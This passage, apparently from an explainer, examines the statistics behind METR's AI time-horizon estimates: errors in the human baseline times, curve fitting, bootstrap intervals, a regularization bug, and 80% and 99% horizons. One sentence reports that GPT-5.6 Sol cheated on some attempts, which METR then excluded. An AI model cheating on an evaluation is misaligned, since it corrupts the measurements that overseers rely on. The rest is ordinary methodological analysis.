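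For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the 50% time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a drop of 36%. With only the private tasks, the corrected figure was 5 hours 20 minutes. The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, whose time horizons were further below the length of the suite's longest tasks.

The method assumes that a trend continues into a region where there can be no data, and the existing data fit that trend only loosely. When METR added as much noise as the data already contained, Opus 4.6's time horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR concluded that the true reduction in the best models' time horizons could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

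It also tried a cruder check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This shortened recent models' time horizons by 10 to 15%. Some models still came out above eight hours, so a few long tasks with wildly overestimated times can't fully explain their results.

The long-run trend is much less sensitive, because almost twelve doublings separate GPT-2's two seconds from o3's 110 minutes. If METR's human times for the tasks that determine o3's result were twice as long as they should be, o3's true time horizon would be about one doubling lower, and the doubling time would change by less than a tenth. METR makes the same general argument in its January note and adds that random noise in the human times had little effect when the 2025 paper tested for it.

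Errors in the human times matter more over a shorter period. Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, or about 2.6 doublings, so a twofold error at the top end would account for more than a third of that growth. The note credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with a similar warning. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for them are consistently too high or too low.

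### A reanalysis that counts the failures

METR's usual confidence intervals treat each human time as exact. Outsiders had difficulty correcting this because METR had not released all the raw timings. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* therefore took the human times as known and warned that the resulting intervals were too narrow.

ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, later estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the time horizons and doubling times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The reanalysis accounted for failed attempts and for tasks with few or no successful attempts.

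Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals for time horizons 14% wider, a modest change given how wide they already were. Accounting for failed attempts, which METR's March analysis did not do, lengthened time horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's noise correction shortens the time horizons of the strongest models, so the two adjustments partly offset each other.

ErnestScribbler also considered an error that makes all the human times too long or all of them too short. If that error were as large as the typical difference between people, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

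Stronger baseliners may have taken the harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested. There is reason to expect it, since METR tried to match people to suitable tasks and let them move on from tasks that were going badly. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and AI progress has been faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check. Kwa and colleagues had recalculated their results using only baseliners whose ability they trusted, then only the fastest or only the slowest time for each task, and found the results largely robust. But even the slowest times on hard tasks would be too short if everyone who attempted those tasks was unusually able.

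### Witkin's objections to the sample and the pay

Witkin's article cites several of these weaknesses in arguing that the plot should be abandoned. Witkin first objects to the sample. METR kept roughly three successful baselines per task, from people recruited mostly through its staff's contacts, some of whom worked on several tasks. Witkin argues that no one can generalise from such a group to software engineers at large, let alone to "humans", the word METR used in publicising the result.

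The second complaint is that METR paid people by the hour in a study that measured how long they took. Only the fastest person on each task could win the speed bonus, so Witkin reasons that the average baseliner would have earned more by slowing down. For example, on a task that takes two hours on average, a baseliner paid $80 an hour would be certain to earn another $80 by working an extra hour. If three equally quick people compete for the $160 speed bonus, each has a one-in-three chance of winning it, which is worth about $53 on average.

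Baseliners earned more by dawdling only when METR had no other task to offer them, because an hour on a new task also paid $80 and brought a chance of new bonuses. Kwa and colleagues describe baseliners giving up on tasks in order to start others. The pay scheme could still have slowed people who had run out of tasks that suited them, and METR has not published a comparison with people paid in some other way.

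Witkin takes the repository experiment and the 50 recordings as proof that the human times are inflated, possibly by a lot. METR agrees that its times are longer than those of experts who know the project. Witkin thinks it makes more sense to compare AI with people who have the relevant expertise, because employers give work to people they expect to succeed. METR instead compares AI with newcomers, partly because an AI agent also starts without background knowledge.

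METR did not comment to Transformer before publication. Its January note doesn't mention Witkin but addresses many of the same issues. In it, METR accepts that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but defends its choices as reasonable and says that applying them consistently mattered most. Consistent conventions protect the trend in time horizons even when the absolute values are wrong.

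Witkin had anticipated this defence and denies that the errors are consistent, arguing that engineers with the right speciality might finish the long tasks in far less time but couldn't finish the very short ones much faster. If so, replacing METR's baseliners with such engineers would narrow the range of human times and lengthen the doubling time. In the few direct comparisons METR has made, the gaps were instead largest on the shortest tasks. But those comparisons concern knowledge of a particular codebase more than choice of speciality, and they include almost no long tasks.

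Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times, and he expects that intervals around those times would be enormous. ErnestScribbler's figure of 14% suggests that random uncertainty in the human times adds little to the intervals around time horizons, but it can't rule out a bias that all the baseliners share because of how METR recruited or paid them.

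Some readers answered that other benchmarks show similar trends. Witkin replied in a comment on Transformer that annotators had guessed many of the human times for those benchmarks, so they can't be used to validate METR's times. Another commenter suggested that Witkin predict in writing how much faster a differently paid group would be, so that METR or another organisation could test the prediction by timing such a group.

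## Fitting the success curve and its uncertainty

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's success rate on each task to the time the task takes humans. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it is easy to fit and explain, but failures on tasks of a few minutes can change a model's estimated success on tasks of ten hours. This mattered little in 2025, when the best models' time horizons were well inside the range of task lengths in the suite, but by early 2026 they were close to its upper end.

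### The formula

METR assumes that a model's probability of succeeding at a task, *p*, follows this formula:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same units. The slope, *β*, sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. METR already has *t* for each task, so it estimates only *h* and *β* for each model.

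A model with *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 0.6 should succeed on a 15-minute task about 70% of the time, because log 60 − log 15 is about 1.39, multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.83, and σ(0.83) is about 0.70. On a four-hour task, the same steps give −0.83 and a success rate of about 30%. On a 60-minute task, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5, which is why *h* is the 50% time horizon. With a steeper slope of 1.2, the success rates would be 84% on 15-minute tasks and 16% on four-hour tasks, but the 50% time horizon would still be an hour.

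The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal (*h*/*t*)^*β*, so with a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve is also symmetrical, though real models' success rates may not be. If a model succeeds 70% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon, the curve implies that it fails 70% of the time on tasks four times as long as the horizon.

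Kwa and colleagues adapted the formula from item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the usual version, a question is hard if few people get it right. METR measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, so a model's ability is expressed as a length of time. METR also gives each model its own slope, while the standard version gives each question one. Because there are far more tasks than models, using one slope per model leaves fewer numbers to estimate. It also lets METR fit each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older ones' time horizons.

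The formula is least realistic for the weakest models. It predicts a success rate close to zero on tasks far too hard for a model, but some of the very short SWAA tasks are multiple-choice questions that a model can guess correctly a quarter of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3, and too little to matter. GPT-2 can't take in enough text to work with METR's scaffolds, so they gave it a score of zero on every longer task. GPT-3, a much stronger model, was run on those tasks and scored zero.

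Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to people by fitting a curve to their baseliners' passes and failures. The baseliners had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR would pay them for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because of the incentives in the pay scheme, and they advise against comparing it with the models' time horizons.

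### Finding the best-fitting curve

For any *h* and *β*, the formula gives a probability for each result METR recorded. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make these results most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*.

Suppose a model passes a 15-minute task in six of eight attempts and a four-hour task in two of eight. A time horizon of one minute would make the six passes on the shorter task very unlikely, and a time horizon of one week would make the six failures on the longer task very unlikely. The best fit is *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 0.79, which reproduces both success rates exactly. With a couple of hundred tasks, no curve can match every success rate, so the best fit only approximates them.

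To find it, METR's software adds up the following quantity over all the tasks and looks for the *h* and *β* that make the total as large as possible:

*w* × (*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*))

*S* is the model's observed success rate on the task, *p* is the success rate the formula predicts, and *w* is the task's family weight, 1/√*n*. TH1.1 has about 80 families, each with one to 20 tasks.

The weights affect what the time horizon describes. The curve would describe a task picked at random from the suite if every task had the same weight, or a task from a randomly picked family if every family had the same total weight. As Fithian points out, METR's square-root weighting is a compromise between the two.

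Because of the logarithms, a confident wrong prediction lowers the total much more than an uncertain one. When a model fails a task, the total drops by about 0.7 if the formula gave it an even chance of success, but by about 6.9 if the formula gave it a 99.9% chance. A few failures on tasks that should be trivial can therefore have a large effect on the fitted curve.

This form of maximum likelihood also wrongly treats repeated attempts at a task as independent, given the success rate the formula predicts. If they were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task should have the same result about 60% of the time. Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time. A model tends to either succeed or fail consistently at a particular task, whatever its length, so eight attempts at one task are much less informative than single attempts at eight different tasks. The fitted curve can still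 be good, but a confidence interval that treated every attempt as independent would be far too narrow.

### Redrawing the suite

METR gets its confidence intervals from a *hierarchical bootstrap*. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on chance by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result each time. METR's version is hierarchical because it draws at three levels:

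1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the original suite. A family can come up more than once, and in a typical draw about 37% of families don't come up at all.
2. Within each of those families, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each of those tasks, draw from the model's attempts in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit a new curve and record the time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the recorded time horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% of the redrawn suites gave a time horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes. Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that he had no idea whether the model's "true" time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

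The interval shows how different the result might have been if METR had written another set of tasks of the same kind and tested the model on them. For most earlier models, it extends about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because METR tests them all on the same tasks, but Kwa still thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

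The interval leaves out any error that is the same in every redrawn suite. Each task keeps its recorded human time, so the interval doesn't include errors in those times, which ErnestScribbler later accounted for. METR also fits the same type of curve to every redrawn suite, so the interval doesn't reflect the chance that the curve has the wrong shape. And since every redrawn suite contains only tasks METR has already built, the interval can't show how a model would do on another kind of work.

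### Why the intervals widen at the top of the suite

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its upper limit is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite.

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. It had few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually failed. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. When a redrawn suite leaves out some of those five, the fitted curve falls more slowly and may not reach 50% until well beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks to check it.

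A small change in the success rate on long tasks also causes a large change in the time horizon. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. A model that succeeds on 45% of attempts at 16-hour tasks would then have a time horizon of about 11 hours. At 55% it would be about 22 hours, and at 65% about 45 hours. When only a handful of tasks are that long, the results on one or two of them could cause a change of this size.

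The same problem made the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol very wide once METR excluded the attempts in which the model cheated.

Many people who saw the plot probably never saw these intervals. According to Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, the estimate for Opus 4.6 did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress, because it was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out only two months earlier. But readers had to hover over the Opus 4.6 point to see its interval, which is wide enough to include GPT-5.2's estimate.

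### The regularization mistake

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models' time horizons too long. The correction cut some of them by 20%, which equals about two months of progress if time horizons double every seven months.

The mistake involved *regularization*, a common technique that penalises extreme values when software fits a curve. It helps when a formula has so many adjustable numbers that it could fit the noise in the data. METR's formula has only two, but the software still subtracted a penalty for steep slopes. Instead of making the weighted total from the previous formula as large as possible, it did this for

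*C* × (weighted total) − *β*²

with *C* set to 10. A slope of 1 has a penalty of 1, and a slope of 0.6 has a penalty of only 0.36. The software therefore accepted a slightly worse match to the data in exchange for a flatter curve.

The effect on the 50% time horizon depends on how strong the model is. The penalty applied only to the slope, so the fitted curve still matched the model's average success rate across the weighted tasks. The flatter curve therefore predicted too little success on short tasks and too much on long ones. This made the time horizon too long for strong models, which reach 50% among the long tasks, and too short for weak models, which reach 50% among the short ones. The time horizons of models in between changed little.

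METR fixed the problem by raising *C* to 100,000. The penalty is still in the code but is now too small to have any practical effect.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues tested different amounts of regularization and found that their trend was not sensitive to it. However, every setting they tried kept at least some penalty, and the models they evaluated were further from the top of the task suite. Their check was adequate for the 2025 trend, but it did not show how much regularization would matter for a single model a year later.

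### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the time horizon

Even without the penalty, the fitted curve can be too flat. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail tasks that should be easy. Because the fitting method gives heavy weight to confident wrong predictions, a few such failures push it towards a flatter curve, which assigns them a higher probability. The flatter curve also predicts more success on long tasks.

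METR demonstrated this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change only added successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

The two sets of figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to somewhat above 0.9. On a five-second task, the flatter curve predicts about one failure in 230 attempts, and the steeper curve about one in 3,000. The software could produce the steeper curve only after METR had removed the failures that would have made it a bad fit.

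Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% time horizon fell substantially in this test. METR thinks this is because its horizon is the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Weaker models fail many long tasks, and those failures constrain the right-hand side of their curves. Much of that side of Opus 4.6's curve lies beyond the longest task, so its position depends on the rest of the curve.

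Results on long tasks can also distort the fit for short ones. Kwa notes that a model's 80% time horizon can get shorter when the model improves on tasks it passes about 20% of the time, because the same two parameters determine both ends of the curve.

The task suite adds to the problem because success rates in the 2025 data jump between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. A smooth curve can't follow that jump, so it fits the data poorly on one side or both.

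### Other curves METR tried

In its March 2026 analysis, METR fitted about a dozen alternatives to the logistic curve to see how much the result depended on it. METR aimed to show the range of plausible results and did not spend much time on each method, so some may not have been set up optimally.

The *fixed slope* version keeps the logistic curve but uses a single value of *β* for all models. The *reliability ceiling* multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so even on a trivial task the predicted failure rate is at least one in 200 attempts. METR based this figure loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 tries. Another variant of the ceiling accounts for how repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

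Another approach uses a curve that flattens out sooner. The *Cauchy* curve replaces σ(*x*) with 1/2 + arctan(*x*)/π, which approaches 100% much more slowly. For a model with a one-hour time horizon and a slope of 1, the logistic curve predicts 99.9% success on a five-second task, while the Cauchy curve predicts about 95%, so a few failures on easy tasks have little effect on the fit. The *Weibull* curve comes from survival analysis and treats a model's failure at a task as a death. METR credits Gus Hamilton with fitting this curve to its data earlier.

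METR also fitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by *least squares*, which minimises the squared difference between the predicted and observed success rates. This method penalises a failure where success was predicted to be almost certain only about four times as heavily as a failure where the predicted chance of success was 50%, compared with ten times under maximum likelihood.

The remaining methods don't assume a particular formula. One is a rolling average of the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two in length. Others include local regression, which fits a separate line around each point, and splines, which are flexible curves made of smoothly joined pieces.

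Among reasonable methods, the longest 50% time horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 1.5 times the shortest. Alternative methods reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 35%, and METR found that other models were generally less affected than Opus 4.6. The table compares four methods for Opus 4.6. The middle column is calculated from METR's noise-corrected results and the percentage changes it reported.

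| Method | 50% time horizon | After correcting for noise in the human times |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 hours | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | about 11.2 hours | 7 hours 4 minutes |
| Weibull | about 11.2 hours | 6 hours 49 minutes |
| Logistic, fixed slope | about 8.4 hours | 7 hours 51 minutes |

The reliability ceiling changes the time horizon surprisingly little, given that removing the failures on short tasks cut it by a quarter. Opus 4.6 presumably fails some of those tasks much more often than once in 200 attempts. After the noise correction, the four results are within about an hour of each other, and the fixed-slope version goes from the shortest time horizon to the longest.

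A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the confidence interval, whose upper limit is more than 12 times its lower limit. But the alternatives mostly move the best models' time horizons in the same direction, while the interval measures the effect of choosing different tasks, which could move the estimate up or down. The evidence about the curve's shape suggests that 12 hours was more likely too high than too low for Opus 4.6.

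For at least one model, METR's choice to score each attempt as pass or fail affected the time horizon more than the curve's shape did. When Kwa and colleagues used partial scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They thought partial scores made better use of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks but overstated what recent models could do, because on most tasks averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching a human's result half the time.

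### Testing the curves on tasks they had not seen

A more flexible curve will usually match the data better, but it may be matching noise. METR therefore tested how well each method predicted results not used for fitting. For each model, it removed one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the remaining results and predicted the success rate on each task in the missing family. It removed whole families because tasks in the same family are so similar that removing single tasks would have made the test too easy.

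METR scored the predictions by squared error and by the logarithmic measure it uses for fitting. The fixed-slope version did best on both. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions, including the one with the regularization mistake, scored worse than it but close to one another.

That mistake had led METR to the fixed slope. There was no good reason to penalise slopes far from zero, but there might be one to penalise slopes far from the average. When METR tried this, predictions on unseen families kept improving as the penalty grew stronger. In the limit, such a penalty gives every model the same slope. METR concluded that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

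Fithian repeated the comparison using 12 combinations of scoring rules and task weights, and the shared slope came out ahead in 11 of them. Splines had not come out ahead in METR's own test, probably because each model had a separate one. Fithian found that a single spline shared by all models predicted better than the shared slope.

These results are a good reason to prefer a shared slope in general, but they are weaker evidence about the strongest models. The tests average over many models, most of them with time horizons well inside the suite's range, and no test can check predictions for tasks longer than any in the suite. Yet the choice matters most for the strongest models, since a shared slope cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon by about 30%. A shared slope would also mean that models are no longer fitted separately, so each new model would slightly change the time horizons of all the models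 already on the plot.

Kwa agreed in the January note that a more flexible curve would be better, and suggested a spline that can only fall as tasks get longer. He gave several reasons METR had not used one. The 80% time horizon, which would benefit most, had begun as something of an afterthought. METR wanted a method that was easy to understand, and it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra numbers. Reproducing the full analysis already took about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the confidence intervals, and a more complex curve would make each fit slower. He recommended the spline to anyone with a large enough benchmark who wants to measure higher success rates.

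## What changes when the reliability cutoff changes

METR publishes two time horizons for each model, one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%. Much real work requires a higher success rate than either. In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures would be serious and the results are hard to check. Employers would learn more about such work from a 99% time horizon, but METR declines to report one.

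### Why METR stops at 80%

METR made 50% its main cutoff because a horizon at that level is the easiest to estimate robustly. It added an 80% cutoff partly to check whether the trend depended on the cutoff. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and METR expects that they would have to be very short, which would make them harder to design and time. The result would also depend much more on the choice of method and on a few broken tasks.

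Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, whereas TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. The number is so large because even a perfect score on 300 tasks would only just rule out a failure rate of 1%. A model that fails 1% of tasks would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time.

To measure a 99% time horizon, METR would also need tasks that are almost free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero.

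### Moving along the curve

METR's fitted curve does give a time horizon for any success rate, whether or not the data can support it. If *q* is the chosen success rate, setting the curve's prediction equal to *q* and solving for the task length gives

*t*(*q*) = *h* × ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^(1/*β*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is the slope. At 80%, (1 − *q*)/*q* is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope.

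For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's March 2026 analysis implies horizons of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is about 10.3 times the 80% horizon, so *β* is log 4/log 10.3, or just under 0.6.

Earlier models had smaller gaps. The table uses METR's estimates from around the time it first measured each model, except that the Opus 4.6 figures include the later regularization fix. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) quotes METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short forum posts, lists those for o3 and GPT-5. The conference version of METR's paper later gave o3 a longer 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

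| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 |

The gap has not widened steadily. Grok 4, released shortly before GPT-5, had a ratio of about 7, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one above 10. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on the original suite at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about 0.87 in the units used here. This slope gives a typical ratio of about 5.

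Part of the widening probably comes from the fitting method. The logistic curve becomes too flat when a strong model fails a few easy tasks, and a flatter curve widens the gap between the two horizons. METR found that reasonable alternative curves shorten recent models' 50% horizons but lengthen their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If all models share one slope, every model's 50% horizon is about 5.2 times its 80% horizon.

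In the first version of the 2025 paper, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. METR still calls the two trends very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend, which would be exactly true if slopes stayed constant. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, however, the 50% horizon in the table grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. This difference shows how much a forecast for 80% or above depends on the slope, but it comes from only two models, measured on different versions of the suite, so it doesn't establish that the trends have separated.

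### Why 20 seconds is not a real 99% horizon

At 99% reliability, (1 − *q*)/*q* is 1/99. With the slope for Opus 4.6, the formula divides the model's 12-hour 50% horizon by about 2,300, giving a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds. The same calculation gives 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Taken literally, these results would mean that the best models' 99% horizon halved over a year in which their 50% horizon grew twelvefold.

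METR altered its data for Opus 4.6 so that the model never fails a task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve fitted to these data gives horizons of 9 hours at 50% and slightly over 2 hours at 80%, which imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Since the model passes every task of that length in the altered data, the four-minute figure comes from the shape of the curve.

### What 50% means for a single task

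An agent with a 50% success rate at some task length might have an even chance on every task of that length, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the other half. METR's curve would look the same in both cases.

Real models fall between the two. Of the tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, eight attempts at the same task would have all had the same result less than 1% of the time. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts had the same result throughout, against about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Even the 60% is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

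Requiring several successes in a row also shortens the horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If a model had the same chance on every task of a given length, it would need an 84% success rate to have an even chance of four successes, and the horizon would shrink about sevenfold, given a typical slope for the curve relating success rate to task length. If the model always passed or always failed each task, the horizon wouldn't shrink at all.

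A user who learns which tasks a model handles well can therefore get much better than 50% reliability on tasks near its time horizon. Some inconsistency within tasks remains, and other benchmarks show a lot of it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. It also reports that over 24 months accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on open-ended tasks.

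### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) estimates that, because of this variation between tasks, METR's 80% figures overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten.

Moss used a Bayesian item-response model, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The probability that a model succeeds is

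*p* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of its human time, but a random term lets tasks of the same length differ. The spread turned out to be large. According to Moss, a sizable share of tasks were as hard for AI as ordinary tasks 22 times as long.

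Because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a ten-minute task of average difficulty, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a third of ten-minute tasks are of average difficulty, a third are easier, with odds 16 times better, and a third are harder, with odds 16 times worse. The model then succeeds on 98.5% of the easier tasks and 20% of the harder ones, so its success rate on a random ten-minute task is 66%. The easier tasks raise the average less than the harder ones lower it, because 80% is already close to the maximum. If the model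 instead has a 50% chance on a task of average difficulty, its success rates on the easier and harder tasks are 94% and 6%, which average to 50%, so the two definitions agree.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. For the best models, the marginal horizon was about six minutes. Moss thought this sounded rather short, given how often models complete longer tasks on the first attempt, but was willing to believe it. Someone deciding whether to give a model an unfamiliar task would want the marginal figure, but Moss argued that METR was reporting something close to the typical one.

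Kwa replied that METR's figure is closer to the marginal one. METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks, without first estimating an average difficulty for each task length. In the example above, the success rate on ten-minute tasks would therefore be 66%, and the hard tasks would already have flattened the curve. Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's method as measuring typical tasks, but still thought the method matched neither definition, because METR doesn't explicitly average over the spread in difficulty. The updated post keeps the claim about 80% horizons in its title.

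A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and also calculated marginal horizons. For recent leading AI models, these were about twice as long as METR's 80% horizons, though mostly within the range of uncertainty. The statistician suspected that Moss's marginal horizons were so much shorter because the two Bayesian models treated human times differently. Moss's model counts errors in researchers' guesses about task length as real differences in difficulty, while the statistician's handled guessed and timed tasks separately and defined the horizon on timed tasks alone. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap.

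METR's later tests are also evidence against a tenfold error. One uses local regression, which estimates the success rate at each length from tasks of similar length, so it approximates the marginal definition without relying on the logistic curve. For Opus 4.6, it gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, close to the logistic curve's 70. If METR's figure were ten times too long, the success rate on hour-long tasks should have been well below 80%. METR's other checks suggest that its 80% horizons are, if anything, too short.

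The dispute affects forecasts less than the factor of ten suggests. In Moss's own projections, using the marginal definition delays the date when AI reaches an 80% horizon of one month by 11 to 20 months, depending on the assumed shape of the trend.

### A half-life for AI agents

Ord's 2025 paper offered a simpler way to convert between success rates. It proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a human would need. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

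*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

and the 50% time horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

A constant failure rate would make sense if long tasks were chains of steps, any of which could ruin the attempt, and if agents rarely recovered from mistakes. It also fixes the ratios between horizons. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

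Ord's curve has one adjustable number per model, and METR's has two. Judging by eye, Ord thought his curve fitted the 2025 data about as well overall, better for some models and worse for others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably near METR's estimate of 15. METR's human baseliners did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

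In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

*p* = e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

Here *λ* sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, rises during the task if *k* is above 1, and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, it was about 0.37. Because this result was consistent, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

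A lower *k* means more success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones, so 99% horizons are shorter than Ord had first suggested. The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic one, and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The table shows that the curves also disagree for Opus 4.6. The constant-rate row starts from the 12-hour horizon, and the other rows are calculated from METR's March 2026 results.

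| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 12 hours | 3 hours 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | about 20 seconds |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1 hour 8 minutes | 8 seconds |

### Do agents become less likely to fail as they go?

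Zhao showed that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates produces a *k* below 1, a possibility Ord had mentioned in a footnote in 2025. The curve therefore can't support conclusions about how agents work, for example that an agent that has worked for an hour without failing has understood the task and is less likely to fail in the second hour.

If half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of eight hours, the agent succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate across all tasks, it would succeed on 34% of two-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 45%, because most of its successes on longer tasks come from those with the eight-hour half-life. The overall failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it never changes within any task.

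Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same failure rate. The horizon for two successes in a row should therefore be half the ordinary one. If the failure rate falls during a task, starting again means repeating the riskiest part, so the horizon should be at most half the ordinary one. A smaller reduction suggests that the failure rate rises during the task.

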